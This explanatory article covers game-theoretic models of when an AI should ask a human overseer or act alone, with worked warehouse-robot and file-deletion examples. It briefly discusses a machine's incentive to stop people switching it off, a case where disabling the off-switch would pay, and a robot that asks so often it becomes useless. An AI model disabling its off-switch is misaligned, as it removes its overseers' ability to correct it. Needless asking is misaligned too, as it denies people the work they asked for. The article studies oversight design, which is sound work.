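# The value of asking a human overseer compared with always acting, when each knows something the other does not

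## Background: acting, asking and overseeing with divided knowledge

An AI system about to act for a person can go ahead or ask her first. Asking gives her a chance to prevent a mistake, but it takes up her time and may leave the decision to someone who knows less about the situation than the system does. Researchers in decision theory, economics and AI safety have built small mathematical models to work out when asking is worthwhile and who benefits from it.

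Software in everyday use already has to choose between asking and acting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped of its own accord, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval before taking an action in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic concedes that the agent may still be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, though asking more on complex tasks looks sensible. To tell whether asking helped, one has to compare what happened after the question with what would have happened without it, which a count of stops cannot show.

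### Who decides what happens

The *proposal* is the action the AI would carry out if nobody intervened. The AI can *act*, which means carrying out the proposal, or *ask*, which means submitting it to the human first. (Many papers write "play" for acting and "wait" for asking.) The human can *trust*, letting the proposal pass, or *oversee*, which means examining it and deciding what to do instead, if anything. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, lay out the four combinations:

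| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI acts** | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | The proposal goes ahead | The human decides: she keeps the proposal, replaces it or stops it |

The human can change the outcome in only one of the four cells, where the AI asks and she oversees. If the AI acts, her willingness to oversee makes no difference. Overman and Bayati deliberately rule out an override because they have in mind highly autonomous systems, where stepping in by force would be impractical or impossible. Human control then depends on the AI's readiness to ask. Most current products, though, let the human step in without being asked. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, interrupt it in around 9% of turns.

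The human and the AI also choose at the same time in this model. The human decides whether she is willing to oversee before she sees whether the AI will ask, because nobody can watch every decision as it comes up. Claude Code's auto-approve setting is a rough real-world counterpart, because users who turn it on decide in advance to trust the AI. New users turn it on fully in about 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

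The baseline for judging any rule about asking is *always acting*, the policy under which the AI never asks and every proposal goes ahead.

### Payoffs, beliefs and private information

Suppose a plumber opens a wall and sees that the old joint will not survive the quick repair he suggested on the phone. The householder cannot see the joint, but she knows that builders are coming next month to tear out the whole bathroom, so a repair that lasts four weeks would be enough for her. The plumber has no way of knowing this. Each of them knows only one of the two facts that determine whether the quick repair is a good idea.

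Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives a warehouse example of the same structure. A robot proposes to grab an item from a top shelf with a fast, long-reach grasp. It can tell from its depth cameras and force sensors whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the operator on the floor cannot see this. The AI's private information, ω, is therefore whether the grasp is safe (ω_L) or harmful (ω_H). The human's private information, θ, is about her own values. She either minds the harm (θ_1) or does not (θ_0), and the robot cannot tell which.

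We compare courses of action by their *expected payoff*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An operator of type θ_1 values a toppled stack at −1,000, a dropped item at −700, a pick that is 30% faster at +500, a fast but slightly misaligned pick at +200, and a normal pick at 0. If the bracket is bad, the stack topples with probability 0.70 and the item drops with probability 0.20, so the grasp has an expected payoff of 0.70 × (−1,000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840. If the bracket is sound, the pick is 30% faster with probability 0.80 and fast but slightly misaligned with probability 0.15, so the expected payoff is 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430.

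The operator does not know which case she is in. She has only a *prior belief*, the probabilities she assigns before any evidence about this particular shelf arrives. Tong sets the prior probability of harm, q, at 0.30. She therefore values the grasp at 0.70 × 430 + 0.30 × (−840) = +49 and would let it go ahead. The robot may know that the bracket is about to give way, but it has only a prior probability b, here 0.5, that she is the type who minds. Neither of them can work out the true payoff alone.

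To get an *updated belief* from a prior and new evidence, one uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each case by the probability of the evidence in that case, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose the operator hears the shelf creak, and that bad brackets creak 90% of the time and good ones 10%. The products are 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 for harm and 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 for safety, so her probability of harm rises from 0.30 to about 0.79. The expected payoff of the grasp falls from +49 to roughly −579, so she would now stop it.

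All of this arithmetic gives both parties the same payoff. Economists call such a pair a team, which Radner (2018) defines as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may base them on different information. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea to AI safety. In its model, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot serves her tastes without adopting them, so if it notices that she wants coffee in the morning, it should aim for her to have some rather than want coffee itself.

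When the human and the AI have a *shared payoff*, asking benefits both or neither, and an hour of the human's attention lowers the AI's score just as it lowers hers. Anything that goes wrong between them then comes from what one of them does not know.

### Why free information cannot hurt

The case for asking rests on a result that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson discussed in 1931. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells her example of a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. He can take his pictures only if the weather is fine.

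Suppose the pictures are worth 100, a wasted trip in the rain loses him 80, and the chance of fine weather is 60%. Going has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 and staying at home has a payoff of 0, so he goes. With a free forecast that is never wrong, he goes on fine Sundays and stays at home on wet ones, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 = 60. The forecast is worth 60 − 28 = 32, which equals the loss of 80 he avoids multiplied by the 40% chance of rain. If a wasted trip lost him nothing, he would go whatever the forecast, so it would be worth nothing to him.

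The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known general proof in 1967. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that he left unpublished, and Leonard Savage had proved it independently in 1954. Write uᵢⱼ for the payoff of act j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true, and E₁, E₂, … for the possible results of a free observation. Then

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

The right side is the agent's expected payoff from choosing one act without observing first. The left side is its expected payoff from observing and then choosing the best act for each result. After observing, the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen anyway, so observing cannot lower the expected payoff. Observing raises it unless a single act is best under every possible result, in which case the information could not change the decision and has no value.

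This last point separates the value of a question from the amount it reveals. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built the principle into an assistant based on a language model. When a request is ambiguous, the assistant simulates the answers a user might give to a clarifying question and estimates how good its response would be after each. It then subtracts the burden on the user of reading and replying, and asks only if the result is better than responding straight away. Many earlier systems picked the question that most reduced uncertainty about what the user meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that a question can score highly on that measure even when the answer has no bearing on the task.

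*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three conditions for Good's theorem. The agent's choice must not shift the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, the agent must later follow through on the plan it now considers best, and its prior must be a proper probability distribution. The first can fail in games, where other players respond to what the agent does, and extra information can then lower expected payoff. An AI that asks a human is in such a game, so we cannot assume the theorem applies.

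### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, found a simple setting in which it does carry over. They were worried that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. They wanted to know what would give a machine a reason to leave the switch alone.

In their game, a robot has one proposal, worth U to the human. The robot can act, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also ask the human, who either lets the proposal through, yielding U, or presses the switch, yielding 0. The robot's goal is a high U, but it has only a probability distribution over U, while the human knows the value. A rational human lets the proposal through when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative.

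Asking therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than 0 or than E[U], the expected payoff from acting. Suppose the robot thinks the proposal is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The expected payoff is 8 − 4 = 4 from acting and 8 from asking. The difference is the expected harm the human prevents, a loss of 20 with probability 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is never worse than the robot's other options when the human is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot also assigns some probability to the proposal being good and some to its being bad. They describe the reasoning as exactly analogous to the theorem on free information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero.

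The benefit comes entirely from the link between her decision and U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of U, the robot in the example would have an expected payoff of 2 and would do better to disable the switch. The benefit also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99% confidence that the proposal is worth +10, acting yields an expected 9.7 and asking 9.9, a gain of only 0.2. A designer cannot fix this by exaggerating the robot's doubt. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted.

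How widely the result applies depends on what the game leaves out, including any penalty for asking. In the 99% case, acting would be better if asking lowered the payoff by more than 0.2. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that, before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion, asks whether it should shut off. The robot would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless.

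The human in the game also knows U, so she knows everything the robot knows about the proposal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the two may have different information about the world, but the case they mention is a robot that lacks some key fact the human has. In the warehouse, the operator lacks a fact the robot has. Because she cannot see the bracket, she may allow a dangerous grasp or stop a good one, and the proof does not cover this case. The main theorem also assumes that the human never makes a mistake, that she and the robot share a payoff, and that there is only one decision, so switching off forfeits no later opportunities.

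One model older than the Off-Switch Game and three later ones frame most of the work on relaxing these assumptions. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework that includes the Off-Switch Game as a special case, lets the human and robot interact over many steps, so that the human can teach and the robot can learn. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side only a partial view of the situation and shows that the best joint policy sometimes has the AI act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational. Overman and Bayati turn the single choice into a repeated one, add penalties for asking and overseeing, and let both sides learn from experience when asking and overseeing are needed. Tong combines private information on both sides with these penalties, in a model simple enough to give an exact formula for the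 value of asking in a single round.

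## The gain over always acting and its three parts

The one-shot form of Tong's model covers a single proposal. The human and the AI both know the prior probability μ(θ, ω) of every combination of θ and ω, and they choose at the same time, as in Overman and Bayati's game. If the AI asks and the human has chosen to oversee, she first learns of the ask, then orders whatever has the highest expected payoff given what she now believes. She can keep the proposal or switch the AI off for the round, which has a payoff of 0. In the general version, she can also order a different action.

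A policy for the pair consists of two sets. B contains the values of ω at which the AI asks, and C contains the human types who oversee. Tong assumes that both parties know the policy in advance, which makes every ask a *credible ask*, one that the human rightly takes as evidence about what the AI knows. If the robot asks only when the bracket is bad, an operator who receives an ask can be certain that the bracket is bad. (An operator who ignored this evidence would have only her prior belief to go on, with quite different results.)

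### Deriving the gain

The payoff of the proposal at a given θ and ω is f. Always acting yields f in every case, so Tong notes how much the payoff from asking differs from f in each possible case.

| What happens | Payoff | Change from always acting |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acts | f | 0 |
| The AI asks and the human trusts | f − c_ask | −c_ask |
| The AI asks and the human oversees | f + D − c_ask − c_ov | D − c_ask − c_ov |

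When the AI acts, the model deducts nothing for the human's willingness to oversee, because it deducts c_ov only when oversight takes place. This row would change if the model accounted for her attention differently.

When the AI asks and the human trusts, the proposal goes ahead as it would have without asking, and the pair lose c_ask. In a single round, asking gains them nothing in this case. It happens because the AI has to decide whether to ask before it knows the human's type, so it sometimes asks people who are content with the proposal.

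When she oversees, her order replaces the proposal, and the correction gain, D, is the payoff of the order minus the payoff of the proposal. D is +840 if she stops a grasp worth −840, and −430 if she stops one worth +430.

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding up gives Tong's Proposition 1:

Δ(B, C) = −c_ask · Σ_{ω∈B} μ(ω) + Σ_{ω∈B} Σ_{θ∈C} μ(θ, ω) · [D_B(θ, ω) − c_ov]

Here μ(ω) is the overall probability of ω. D carries the subscript B because the human's order depends on what the ask tells her, and that depends on when the AI asks. Collecting the terms leaves three parts:

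gain = expected correction gain − c_ask × P(the AI asks) − c_ov × P(the AI asks and the human oversees)

The best policy is the pair of sets with the highest Δ. The payoffs when the AI acts cancel out of the comparison, so one can compute the gain without knowing them. This helps in the warehouse example, where Tong gives no numbers for the payoffs of θ_0, the operator who does not mind the harm.

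### The warehouse robot in full

The grasp is worth −840 or +430 to an operator of type θ_1, depending on the bracket, with q = 0.30 and b = 0.5. The operator's type is independent of the bracket. Asking costs 100, and overseeing costs nothing. Tong assumes that an operator of type θ_0 values the grasp at zero or more in both cases, and so never has a reason to stop it. The operator can only let the grasp pass or stop it, which seems right for someone with no training in robotics.

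Let the robot ask only when the bracket is bad, and let only θ_1 oversee. There are four combinations:

| | Operator minds (θ_1) | Operator does not mind (θ_0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bracket sound** | Probability 0.35. The robot acts. Change: 0 | Probability 0.35. The robot acts. Change: 0 |
| **Bracket bad** | Probability 0.15. She stops the grasp. Change: 840 − 100 = +740 | Probability 0.15. She trusts. Change: −100 |

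The gain over always acting is 0.15 × 740 − 0.15 × 100 = 96. It is the sum of three parts. Corrections contribute 0.15 × 840 = 126, asking contributes −0.30 × 100 = −30, and oversight contributes 0.

Half of the 30 is lost by asking operators who do not mind. A robot that could already tell the two types apart would avoid that loss and raise the gain to 111. So in this example, learning beforehand which operators mind would be worth up to 15 per proposal to the robot, on average.

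Now suppose that examining a proposal reduces the payoff by 40. (This figure and the variations that follow are not Tong's, but they use the same formula.) The robot asks and the operator examines in 15% of cases, so oversight reduces the gain by 0.15 × 40 = 6, to 90.

If the robot asks every time, the operator learns nothing from the ask about whether the bracket is sound. She still puts the probability of harm at 0.30, values the grasp at +49, and lets it pass. Corrections are therefore worth 0, asking subtracts 100 every time, and the gain is −100. Ordering her to stop every grasp she hears about would be worse. It would prevent 126 of expected harm but forgo 0.35 × 430 = 150.5 of expected benefit, and asking would still subtract 100, for a gain of −124.5.

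### Choosing both rules together

The same operator, with the same values, stops the grasp under the selective rule and lets everything pass under the indiscriminate rule. A designer therefore cannot measure how good the operator's corrections are, treat that number as fixed, and then work out when the robot should ask.

The two sides also cannot reliably find the best policy by each improving its own rule in turn. Meshram (2021), in *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games*, calls a policy *team-optimal* if no other joint policy does better, and *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the result by changing only their own rule. Every team-optimal policy is person-by-person optimal, but a person-by-person optimal policy can still be poor.

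When the robot always acts without asking and the operator always trusts it, neither can improve on a gain of 0 by changing alone, although they could gain 96 by changing together. If only the robot changes, its asks reduce the gain without affecting what it does. If only the operator changes, nothing happens, because she receives no asks. A company that tested asking with operators who habitually approve everything would therefore find that it doesn't help.

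The following table shows some of the possible policies with the cost of oversight at 40.

| The robot asks when the bracket is | Who oversees | Corrections | Asking | Oversight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bad | θ_1 | +126 | −30 | −6 | +90 |
| bad | both types | +126 | −30 | −12 | +84 |
| bad | nobody | 0 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| sound | θ_1 | 0 | −70 | −14 | −84 |
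| bad or sound | nobody | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| bad or sound | θ_1 | 0 | −100 | −20 | −120 |

With two values of ω and two human types, there are four possible sets B and four possible sets C, so all sixteen pairs can be checked by hand. With ten of each, there are about a million pairs. But once B is fixed, each human type's best choice no longer depends on what the other types do. A human should oversee if the average value of her corrections over the asks she would receive exceeds c_ov. This leaves only 1,024 sets B to try, though that number still doubles with each additional value of ω the AI can distinguish. Saldi, Karıksız and colleagues (2019) note in *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems* that computing the optimum for team problems in general is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

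### Why randomising does not help

Tong's formula covers only policies in which the AI either always asks at a given ω or never does. A little randomness might seem to help, for example if the AI also asked in some of the safe cases so that the operator got used to responding.

Suppose the robot always asks when the bracket is bad and asks with probability x when it is sound, with free oversight again. Asking costs 100 × (0.3 + 0.7x) = 30 + 70x. If the θ_1 operator stops every grasp she hears about, corrections are worth 0.5 × (0.3 × 840 − 0.7x × 430) = 126 − 150.5x. If she lets every grasp pass, they are worth 0. She does whichever is better, so the gain is

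G(x) = −30 − 70x + max(0, 126 − 150.5x).

The gain is 96 at x = 0 and −100 at x = 1. At x = 0.5 it is −14.25, which is below −2, the average of the two ends. For each fixed order the operator might give, the gain is a straight line in x. When the operator picks the better order at each x, the gain follows whichever line is higher. The resulting curve is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. A convex function on an interval has its maximum at one end.

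Tong's proof uses the same argument in more dimensions. If ω has many values, the probabilities of asking at each value form a multi-dimensional cube. The gain is convex, so its maximum lies at a corner, where every probability is 0 or 1. Saldi and colleagues give a version for teams in general, in which expected cost is linear in the randomised policy and the extreme points of the set of such policies are deterministic. Garber and colleagues rely on the same fact when they restrict their analysis to deterministic policies.

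Meshram adds that even a coordinator who sends both members the same random signal cannot help them unless the signal is correlated with the state of the world, in which case the team benefits from the information it carries. The result also holds only when the members share a payoff. In Meshram's example of two teams with opposed interests, randomising can help a team by making it harder to predict, but a robot and an operator who want the same thing lose by being unpredictable to each other.

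### When asking is worthwhile

For the two-case model with an off switch, Tong reduces the whole problem to one comparison (Corollary 1). Write f_1H for the payoff of the proposal when the human minds and the proposal is harmful, which is −840 in the warehouse. The gain from asking only in the harmful case, with only θ_1 overseeing, is

Δ = q · [b(|f_1H| − c_ov) − c_ask].

It is positive exactly when b exceeds the threshold

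b* = c_ask / (|f_1H| − c_ov).

In the warehouse, the threshold b* is 100/840, or about 0.12. With a cost of oversight of 40, it is 0.125. The best policy is to ask when the proposal is harmful if b is above the threshold, and always to act if b is below it. Asking in the safe case as well never helps, because it adds cost and makes the operator's evidence worse.

The prior probability of harm, q, multiplies the rest of the expression for the gain, so it changes the size of the gain but not its sign. The policy's gains and losses all occur when the bracket is bad, and each ask then yields 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. If brackets are bad 30% of the time, the gain per proposal is 96, and if they are bad 3% of the time, it is 9.6, but the robot should ask in either case. It sees the bracket before it chooses, so the general frequency of bad brackets doesn't help it decide.

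The robot does need to know b, because it cannot see the operator's values. At b = 0.10, nine in ten operators are assumed not to mind if the stack falls. Asking then prevents an average loss of 84 but incurs a loss of 100, so the robot should carry out the grasp even though it knows the stack will probably fall.

The independence from q holds only if the robot is right about the bracket. Suppose its sensors catch every bad bracket but also raise a false alarm on 10% of sound ones, and it asks at every alarm. Tong does not treat this case, but the calculation is the one for x = 0.1 above, and the gain at q = 0.30 drops from 96 to about 74. The general formula becomes 320q − 31.5(1 − q), because at each false alarm the robot loses 100 by asking, and half of the operators then give up a grasp worth 430. The gain is negative when q is below about 0.09, so with even a modest rate of false alarms,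 the robot should stop asking once real harm becomes rare enough.

Tong also assumes that the operator's type is independent of the state of the bracket. If operators who mind tend to work in the aisles with the oldest racks, the number to compare with b* is the probability that the operator minds given that the bracket is bad. If that probability were 0.8, the gain from the selective policy would be 0.30 × (0.8 × 840 − 100), or about 172, even if only half of all operators minded. Tong does not analyze such correlations in general.

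### How far the parts can be separated

For any given policy, the three parts add up exactly to the gain. With a cost of oversight of 40, they are +126, −30 and −6, which total 90. But they cannot be improved one at a time. Although corrections bring in 126 and asking costs only 30, asking more would not necessarily increase the gain. In the warehouse, extending the questions to every case brings corrections down to 0.

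A similar problem arises in valuing the operator's corrections. If oversight is free but her stop button fails, a robot that keeps asking as before loses the pair the 126, leaving a gain of −30. If the robot knows about the fault, it stops asking and the gain is 0, so the loss is only 96. Both figures are correct. The corrections contribute 126 to the gain under the robot's original policy, and the best achievable gain falls by 96 when she cannot make them.

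With B and C fixed, raising the cost of asking by 1 lowers the gain by the probability that the AI asks, which is 0.30 here. Raising the cost of oversight by 1 lowers the gain by the probability that the AI asks and the human oversees, which is 0.15 here. Nothing else in the formula changes, because the human's order, once she is overseeing, does not depend on either cost.

The best gain is the highest of these straight lines, one for each policy. As long as the same policy stays best, the gain falls at that policy's rate. Economists call this an envelope theorem. The textbook versions assume that choices can vary smoothly, which a finite list of policies does not allow, but *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) shows that the result holds for any set of choices, wherever the best value has a derivative.

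So if asking in the warehouse costs 110 instead of 100, the gain falls by 3, to 93. A company that logs how often its system asks, and how often someone then examines the proposal, already has both rates. If its current policy is close to the best one, it can use these rates to work out the value of a slightly quicker approval screen without a new model of its users. People cannot examine more asks than they receive, so reducing the cost of asking by 1 is always worth at least as much as reducing the cost of oversight by 1.

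The best policy may change when the changes are larger. In the warehouse this happens when the cost of asking reaches 420. Above that cost the robot should never ask, so the gain stays at 0. Extrapolating from the current rate of asking would instead predict a gain of −24 at a cost of 500. Conversely, if the cost starts at 500, the log shows a rate of zero, and extrapolating from it would predict no gain from lowering the cost. Cutting the cost to 100 would actually raise the gain to 96. Extrapolation can understate the best gain but never overstate it, because each policy's gain is a straight line in the cost and the best gain is the highest of those lines.

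### Always acting and other baselines

Every gain so far is measured against always acting. In Tong's model, acting is the only thing the AI can do without asking. In the Off-Switch Game, the robot can also switch itself off, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure its incentive to ask against whichever is better, acting or switching off.

Asking can gain much more over always acting than over the better of acting and switching off. For example, suppose a proposal is worth +10 with probability 0.2 and −20 with probability 0.8, and the human knows which it is. Acting has an expected payoff of −14, switching off has 0, and asking has +2. Asking therefore beats always acting by 16 but beats switching off by only 2. The other 14 comes from avoiding a proposal with a negative expected payoff, which the robot could have done without asking.

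Designers of ordinary software faced the same choice in the late 1990s. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program that estimated from the text of a message how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar, ask the user whether to do so, or do nothing. Horvitz assigned each option one utility for when the user wanted the service and another for when the user did not. These utilities determined two probability thresholds. LookOut should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the higher one.

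The ratings in this example are invented and run from 0 to 1. If the user wants the calendar, acting scores 1, asking 0.85 and doing nothing 0.4. If the user does not want it, acting scores 0, asking 0.6 and doing nothing 0.8. Asking is then the best option when the probability that the user wants the calendar is between about 31% and 80%. At 20%, acting scores 0.20, asking 0.65 and doing nothing 0.72, so asking is much better than always acting but worse than doing nothing.

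Tong's robot has no such option, so let us add one and allow it to drop the grasp without asking, at no cost. The results from here on are not in Tong's paper. When the bracket is bad, dropping has a payoff of 0 for either type of operator. If the robot asks, a θ_1 operator stops the grasp, for a payoff of −c_ask − c_ov. A θ_0 operator lets it pass, for a payoff of f_0H − c_ask, where f_0H is what the harmful grasp is worth to someone who does not mind the harm. Averaging over the two types, asking beats dropping only if

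(1 − b) · f_0H > c_ask + b · c_ov.

With Tong's numbers, f_0H must therefore be above 200, or above 240 if oversight costs 40. The next table compares the policies for a bad bracket when oversight is free. If the bracket is sound, the robot acts under every policy.

| Value of the harmful grasp to θ_0 (f_0H) | Gain from dropping it | Gain from asking | Advantage of asking over the better of dropping and acting |
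|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +126 | +96 | −30 |
| 200 | +96 | +96 | 0 |
| 430 | +61.5 | +96 | +34.5 |
| 840 | 0 | +96 | +96 |

The gain over always acting is 96 in every row, but asking may be a mistake, make no difference or be a large improvement, depending on a number that Tong never needs to specify. We can guess that number from the rest of the example. A grasp on a bad bracket ends in a normal pick 10% of the time and in a mishap otherwise. An operator who is indifferent to mishaps and values a normal pick at 0, as under θ_1, values that mixture at 0. For the mixture to be worth 200, she would have to value a normal pick at 2,000 or place a positive value on the stack coming down. A robot that is free to drop the grasp should therefore do so without asking.

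Tong also gives a software version of the story, in which the case for asking is stronger. A coding agent proposes to rewrite the login system of a company whose chief executive has no technical background, but finds that the rewrite will cause occasional login failures under heavy use. An executive who cares more about speed than reliability might still want the rewrite, and would lose out if the agent dropped it without saying so. Asking is worthwhile when one person would refuse the harm and another would gladly accept it.

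The gain also depends on how bad always acting is. Suppose the grasp on a bad bracket were worth −940 to a θ_1 operator instead of −840. The gain from asking would rise from 96 to 111, but only because always acting would be worse. Nobody would be better off, because the operator stops the grasp in both cases. A large gain may therefore be a sign of good oversight or of dangerous proposals, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

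Always acting is a reasonable standard for the warehouse in one respect. If operators had to give a standing instruction to allow or forbid long-reach grasps, both types would allow them, since the grasp is worth +49 to θ_1 and at least 0 to θ_0. This stops being true when q passes about 0.34. At q = 0.80 the grasp is worth −586 to θ_1, and she would forbid it. If forbidding it had no downside, her instruction would gain 0.5 × 586 = 293 over always acting, more than the 0.80 × 320 = 256 gained by a robot that asks.

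Decision theorists usually avoid the problem by taking the best uninformed decision as the baseline. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, defines the value of a signal as the reduction in expected loss from using it optimally instead of making the best choice without it. That value, like the value of Good's free observation, cannot be negative, but the gain over always acting can be, because asking itself reduces the payoff. The gain can also be positive when neither party gives the other useful information.

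When people assist AI systems or the reverse, the same work focuses on the joint value of what the two sides know, rather than the value of either side's information alone. The warehouse example shows why. Suppose there are no costs, the robot can drop the grasp, and the harmful grasp is worth 430 to θ_0. The best policy using only what the robot knows is to drop the grasp whenever the bracket is bad, for a gain of 61.5. The best policy using only what the operator knows is to let every grasp go ahead, for a gain of 0. The best policy using both is to stop the grasp only when the bracket is bad and the operator minds, for a gain of 126.

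The Shapley value, a common way to divide such a total, averages what each contribution adds over every order in which the contributions could arrive. The robot's knowledge adds 61.5 if it comes first and 126 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 93.75, and the operator's share is the remaining 32.25. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses Shapley values to credit the signals available to a person and an AI who decide together, but acknowledges that this does not fully deal with signals that are useful only in combination. The shares also depend on the unspecified payoff of θ_0. If the harmful grasp is worth 0 to her, the robot's knowledge is credited with all 126 and the operator's with nothing. If it is worth 840 or more, neither's knowledge is useful without the other's, and each is credited with 63.

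## Which side's knowledge should decide

Each question in the warehouse carries a penalty of 100, which is one good reason for the robot not to ask about everything. In Garber and colleagues' Partially Observable Off-Switch Game, asking only in some cases can be the best policy even though questions carry no penalty.

The AI and the human have the same choices as in the original Off-Switch Game, and the human is still rational, but she may no longer know everything that matters. The state of the world is random, and the AI and the human each observe something that may be informative about it. Their shared payoff depends on the state and on whether the proposal goes ahead, but not on whether the AI asked first.

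### The File Deletion Game

A user wants to delete some files, and her AI assistant writes code to do it. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. The proposal is to run the code.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
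|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 fails without doing much damage. Code that works is worth more on version 2.0 because it runs faster. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the AI always asks, the user learns nothing from being asked. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets it run. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

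Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user gives the same orders as before, but the expected payoff rises to 7/4, the best the pair can do.

| State (each has probability 1/4) | Always acting | Always asking | Asking only about modern code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, legacy code | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Version 1.0, modern code | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2.0, legacy code | −1 | −1 | −1 |
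| Version 2.0, modern code | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| **Expected payoff** | **1/2** | **1** | **7/4** |

The extra 3/4 comes entirely from the first row. A user who is asked about everything stops legacy code on version 1.0 because she cannot tell it apart from the modern code that would crash her computer. If the AI asks only about modern code, it runs the legacy code without asking, and she is right to stop anything it asks about on version 1.0. She answers the AI's questions the same way in both cases, so the improvement does not depend on her working out why it asked.

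Both ways of asking prevent the crash, which gains 5/4 compared with always acting. Selective asking keeps all of that gain, while always asking loses 3/4 by stopping code that would have worked, leaving a net gain of 1/2.

The pair would reach 2 if they ran the code only where it works. They fall short by 1/4 because legacy code still runs, and fails, on version 2.0. To prevent that, the AI would have to ask about legacy code too, and the user would again have no way to tell the two types apart.

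### When one side can take every decision

The AI's observation is *redundant* if it contains no information about the state beyond what is in the human's observation. Garber and colleagues prove that in this case the AI can always ask without loss. If instead the human's observation is redundant given the AI's, the AI never needs to ask.

Always asking the human is optimal when the AI's observation is only a degraded copy of hers. If the AI saw an exact copy instead, it would know nothing she does not, so leaving every decision to her would be optimal. Degrading the copy cannot raise the best achievable payoff. It also leaves the payoff from always asking unchanged, because that policy does not use the AI's observation, so always asking is still optimal.

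The general result requires only that the human know at least as much as the AI about the things that affect the payoff. She does not have to know the whole state, or even exactly what the AI has observed. The original Off-Switch Game is a special case in which the human knows everything the robot knows and also knows her own values.

Suppose each side can send one message before the AI chooses, with no penalty for sending it. If the AI can report its entire observation, it can always ask. If the human can report hers, the AI never needs to ask. In the File Deletion Game, one word is enough. The AI can say "legacy" or "modern" and let the user decide, or the user can say "1.0" or "2.0" and let the AI decide. The payoff is 2 whether the AI always asks or never does.

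One side can sometimes make every decision even when the other has private knowledge. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) distinguishes knowing something extra from knowing something that changes the best action. Suppose legacy code were worth +3 on version 1.0 and +1 on version 2.0, and modern code were worth −5 and −2. The version number would help predict the payoff but wouldn't change the best action, so the AI could run all legacy code and drop all modern code without knowing the version.

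If the AI and the human each know something relevant that the other does not, the AI has to judge whether the human's knowledge will help without seeing it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) examines this problem for a classifier that can hand cases to a human expert. On the same input, the expert may be more or less accurate than the classifier, depending on what only she can see. A rule based only on the input has to use her average accuracy for that input. If that average is too low, the classifier never hands her those cases, even the ones she would have been more likely to get right.

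### Better information can mean fewer questions

Giving either side better information never lowers the payoff of the best policy pair. Garber and colleagues derive this counterpart of Good's theorem from a result in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010), which compares information structures for players who want the same thing. However, an AI does not always ask more often when the human knows more.

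In a variant of the File Deletion Game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability. The code is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the AI knows which.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

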